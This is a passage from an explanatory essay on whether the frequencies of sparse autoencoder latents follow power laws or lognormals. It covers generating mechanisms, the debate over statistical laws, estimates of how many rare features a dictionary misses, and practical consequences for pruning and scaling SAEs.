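A minimum value changes this result. In an example from Mitzenmacher, a person's income doubles with probability 1/3 at each step and halves with probability 2/3. Without a minimum, incomes spread out into an ever wider lognormal whose median falls towards zero. If people at the lowest level stay there instead of dropping further, incomes settle into a stable distribution, in which as many people move up from each level to the next as move back down. Moving up is half as likely as moving down, so each level holds half as many people as the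 one below. The share of people above a given income halves each time that income doubles, which is a power law with α = 2. If incomes doubled with probability 1/4 and halved with probability 3/4, each level would hold a third as many people as the one below, and α would be about 2.58.

Random stopping times have a similar effect. Suppose items start at size x_min, grow exponentially at rate µ and die at a constant rate λ. An item needs a time of ln(x/x_min)/µ to reach size x, and the chance that it survives that long is

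exp(−λ·ln(x/x_min)/µ) = (x/x_min)^(−λ/µ).

The sizes at death therefore follow a power law with α = 1 + λ/µ. Shalizi (2010), in *So, You Think You Have a Power Law, Do You?*, applies the idea to the piles of paper on his office floor. He assumes only that new piles start at a constant rate, but the argument works only if old piles also disappear at a constant rate or the number of piles grows exponentially.

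If the growth is also random, stopping every item at the same time gives a lognormal distribution. Exponentially distributed stopping times instead give two power laws that meet at a transition point, which Mitzenmacher calls a double Pareto distribution. The logarithm of a double Pareto variable follows a Laplace distribution, roughly the shape that Gao and colleagues saw in the importance of SAE latents. That resemblance is too loose to show that latents grow this way.

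Newman shows that even random typing produces a power law in word frequencies. If one keystroke in five is a space and the rest are spread evenly over 26 letters, each extra letter makes a particular word 32.5 times rarer but multiplies the number of possible words by 26. The table shows that four quite different processes can give nearly the same exponent.

| Process | Setting | Density exponent |
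|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | A tenth of links are random | 2.1 |
| Multiplicative growth with a minimum | Doubles one time in three, otherwise halves | 2 |
| Exponential growth with random deaths | Death rate equals growth rate | 2 |
| Random typing | 26 letters, a space one time in five | 1.94 |

Several studies report a rank exponent near 1 for SAE latents, which corresponds to α near 2 and so fits all four. The cause may even lie outside the trained network, since a random layer can pass on the spectrum of its input. To separate such explanations, Shalizi's notebook *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series* recommends "differential diagnosis", which means testing for other consequences of a mechanism that competing mechanisms do not share.

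Mitzenmacher (2005), in *The Future of Power Law Research*, complains that researchers have proposed far too many models and validated almost none. He suggests testing models by watching a system change over time. Ayonrinde's suggestion that latents gain firings by preferential attachment would be easy to test this way, because researchers can save an SAE repeatedly during training. Under preferential attachment, percentage gains should vary less among common latents than among rare ones, because a common latent's gain is the sum of many small gains. Under multiplicative growth, the variation should be the same for both.

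### Stumpf and Porter's challenge

In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter argued in *Science* that a power law needs both statistical support and a mechanism, and that most reported ones lack them. Johnston's *Pondering the power law* summarises the common reasoning they were responding to, which is that if earthquakes and measles outbreaks share a power law, similar dynamics must drive both. The table above shows why this reasoning fails in general, although it has worked well for phase transitions.

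Stumpf and Porter also argued that even well-supported power laws seldom provide new insight. Their best example of a well-supported one was the relation between body size and metabolism in animals, which has theoretical support and holds over many orders of magnitude. Like SAE error curves, it relates two quantities and is not a distribution.

One of their arguments relies on a theorem that applies only to quantities with infinite variance. They say that power laws should appear for no special reason, because sums of heavy-tailed quantities generally have power-law tails. But lognormals are heavy-tailed and have finite variance, so the sum of many independent lognormals tends towards a normal distribution.

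The economist Robin Hanson replied that the evidence they cited supported power laws. In *Rah Power Laws* he counted only three datasets with less than moderate support in the study by Clauset and colleagues. Shalizi, a co-author of that study, answered in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) that the study had rejected a power law outright for seven of the 24 datasets, and that many of the rest needed an exponential cutoff. Hanson and Shalizi were reading the same results, and Altmann finds that most lasting disputes about statistical laws are likewise more about methods and interpretation than about new data.

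The cutoff matters because Hanson had used fitted exponents to judge which kinds of disaster could become catastrophic. A cutoff at size L multiplies the density by exp(−x/L), which makes events of size 10L about 22,000 times rarer than under the pure power law. Hanson accepted that the cutoff reduced his worst-case fears.

### How many rare features does a dictionary miss?

For SAEs, the risky extrapolation is to rare features rather than to large disasters. Suppose a dictionary contains every feature that occurs on at least one token in a million, and a researcher wants to know how many more it would contain if the threshold were one in a billion.

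If frequencies fall with a rank exponent of 1.1, the number of features above frequency f is proportional to f^(−1/1.1). Lowering the limit a thousandfold then multiplies the number of features found by 1,000^(1/1.1), or about 530. If the frequencies are instead lognormal with a median of 10^−5 and σ = 2, about 87.5% of all features are already above the original limit, so lowering it can add only about 14% to the number found.

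| Lowest detectable frequency | Features, power law | Features, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^−7 | 8.1 | 1.13 |
| 10^−8 | 66 | 1.14 |
| 10^−9 | 534 | 1.14 |

A dictionary of 100,000 features would be missing about 53 million others under the power law, but only 14,000 under the lognormal. The exact exponent matters much less. The total number of features would be 1,000 times the dictionary's size with a rank exponent of 1.0, and about 320 times with an exponent of 1.2.

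The missing features also matter more under the power law than under the lognormal. If the most common feature occurs on half of all tokens, then under the power law, features rarer than 10^−6 account for about 16% of all occurrences of features more frequent than 10^−9. Under the lognormal, they account for less than 0.1%. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* mentions an extraordinary number of very rare features as one possible reason why SAEs miss structure. Under the lognormal, these features could not account for much of the reconstruction error unless they were unusually strong when active.

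A power law confirmed among the common features would cover only frequencies above x_min, and the missing features lie below it, so it would not establish how many are missing. Suppose the true frequencies follow the double Pareto distribution, with α = 2 above a transition at 10^−6. The power law is then exact above the transition, and extending it to 10^−9 predicts 1,000 times as many features. But in Mitzenmacher's version of this distribution, half of all values lie above the transition, so the true number of features is at most twice the number above it.

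Statisticians can estimate unseen types without assuming a curve, but only over a short range. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts how many new words would appear in additional text t times as long as the original:

new words ≈ t·Φ₁ − t²·Φ₂ + t³·Φ₃ − …,

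where Φ_k is the number of words that appear k times. For t = 1, the first two terms give 10,033 new words, and the later terms adjust this figure. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the estimator works well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond that. Going from 10^−6 to 10^−9 requires about 1,000 times as many tokens, so t is 999 and the second term is almost a million times Φ₂. An estimate over that range has to assume a curve, and the assumed curve largely determines the answer.

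An SAE also has no latent for a feature it missed, so researchers cannot use it to record the feature's first appearance as a biologist would record a new species. They can instead take concepts the model is known to have and check how many have features in the SAE. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could name every London borough. The largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A check like this estimates the missing share for one category without any assumption about the distribution.

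The number of active latents is a poor substitute for such a check. Templeton and colleagues also called a latent dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens. By that definition, 2% were dead in their dictionary of about 1 million latents and 65% in the one of 34 million, so the larger dictionary had 32 times as many latents but only about 11 times as many live ones. They expected better training to reduce the dead share, so this slowdown does not show that the model was running out of features. Some latents counted as dead may also just fire rarely. A latent that fires on each token independently with a probability of one in 10 million has a 37% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens.

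### When the exact form does not matter

Stumpf and Porter considered it far more important to know whether a distribution is heavy-tailed than whether it is a power law. Many practical decisions about SAEs don't require knowing either, because the measured frequencies are enough.

Pruning rare latents is one such decision. In the histogram by Song and colleagues, the two rarest bins hold 16% of the latents. The bin edges imply that pruning these latents would remove at most 2.4% of all firings, and no fitted curve could improve on that bound by much. The bound does not measure how important the lost latents are, and a rare latent might respond to something dangerous.

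It is also easy to estimate what share of future firings would be lost by removing the latents that have not fired in a sample. The chance that the next firing comes from such a latent is roughly the number of latents that fired exactly once, divided by the total number of firings. If 500 latents fired exactly once in a sample of 100 million tokens, with 32 latents active on each token, only about one later firing in 6 million would come from a latent that had not fired in the sample. This estimate, due to the statistician I. J. Good, holds for any distribution if the firings are roughly independent.

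Researchers can use a fitted curve to divide computing power between a larger dictionary and longer training, and small errors in the curve do little harm. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents and the best number of training steps both grew approximately as powers of the computing budget, and they used such fits to plan their largest run. The loss changes slowly near the best division, so another curve that fitted the same data would probably have led to a similar result, at least for budgets close to those tested. They also tried several learning rates around the fitted value.

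Comparisons between methods can also be robust. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested several ways of recovering known features from artificial data, with equal and then Zipfian feature frequencies. In the hardest version of the task, where the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the activations, they ranked the same under both distributions, though the best method's lead was smaller under the Zipfian one. That ranking is therefore unlikely to reverse under a lognormal with a spread similar to the Zipf curve's.

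But the spread itself can matter a lot. When Song and colleagues generated artificial features with a rank exponent of 2.0, their SAEs recovered only the most common groups well and represented the vast majority poorly. Anyone who tests an SAE on artificial data should therefore try several degrees of inequality before deciding which heavy-tailed curve to use.
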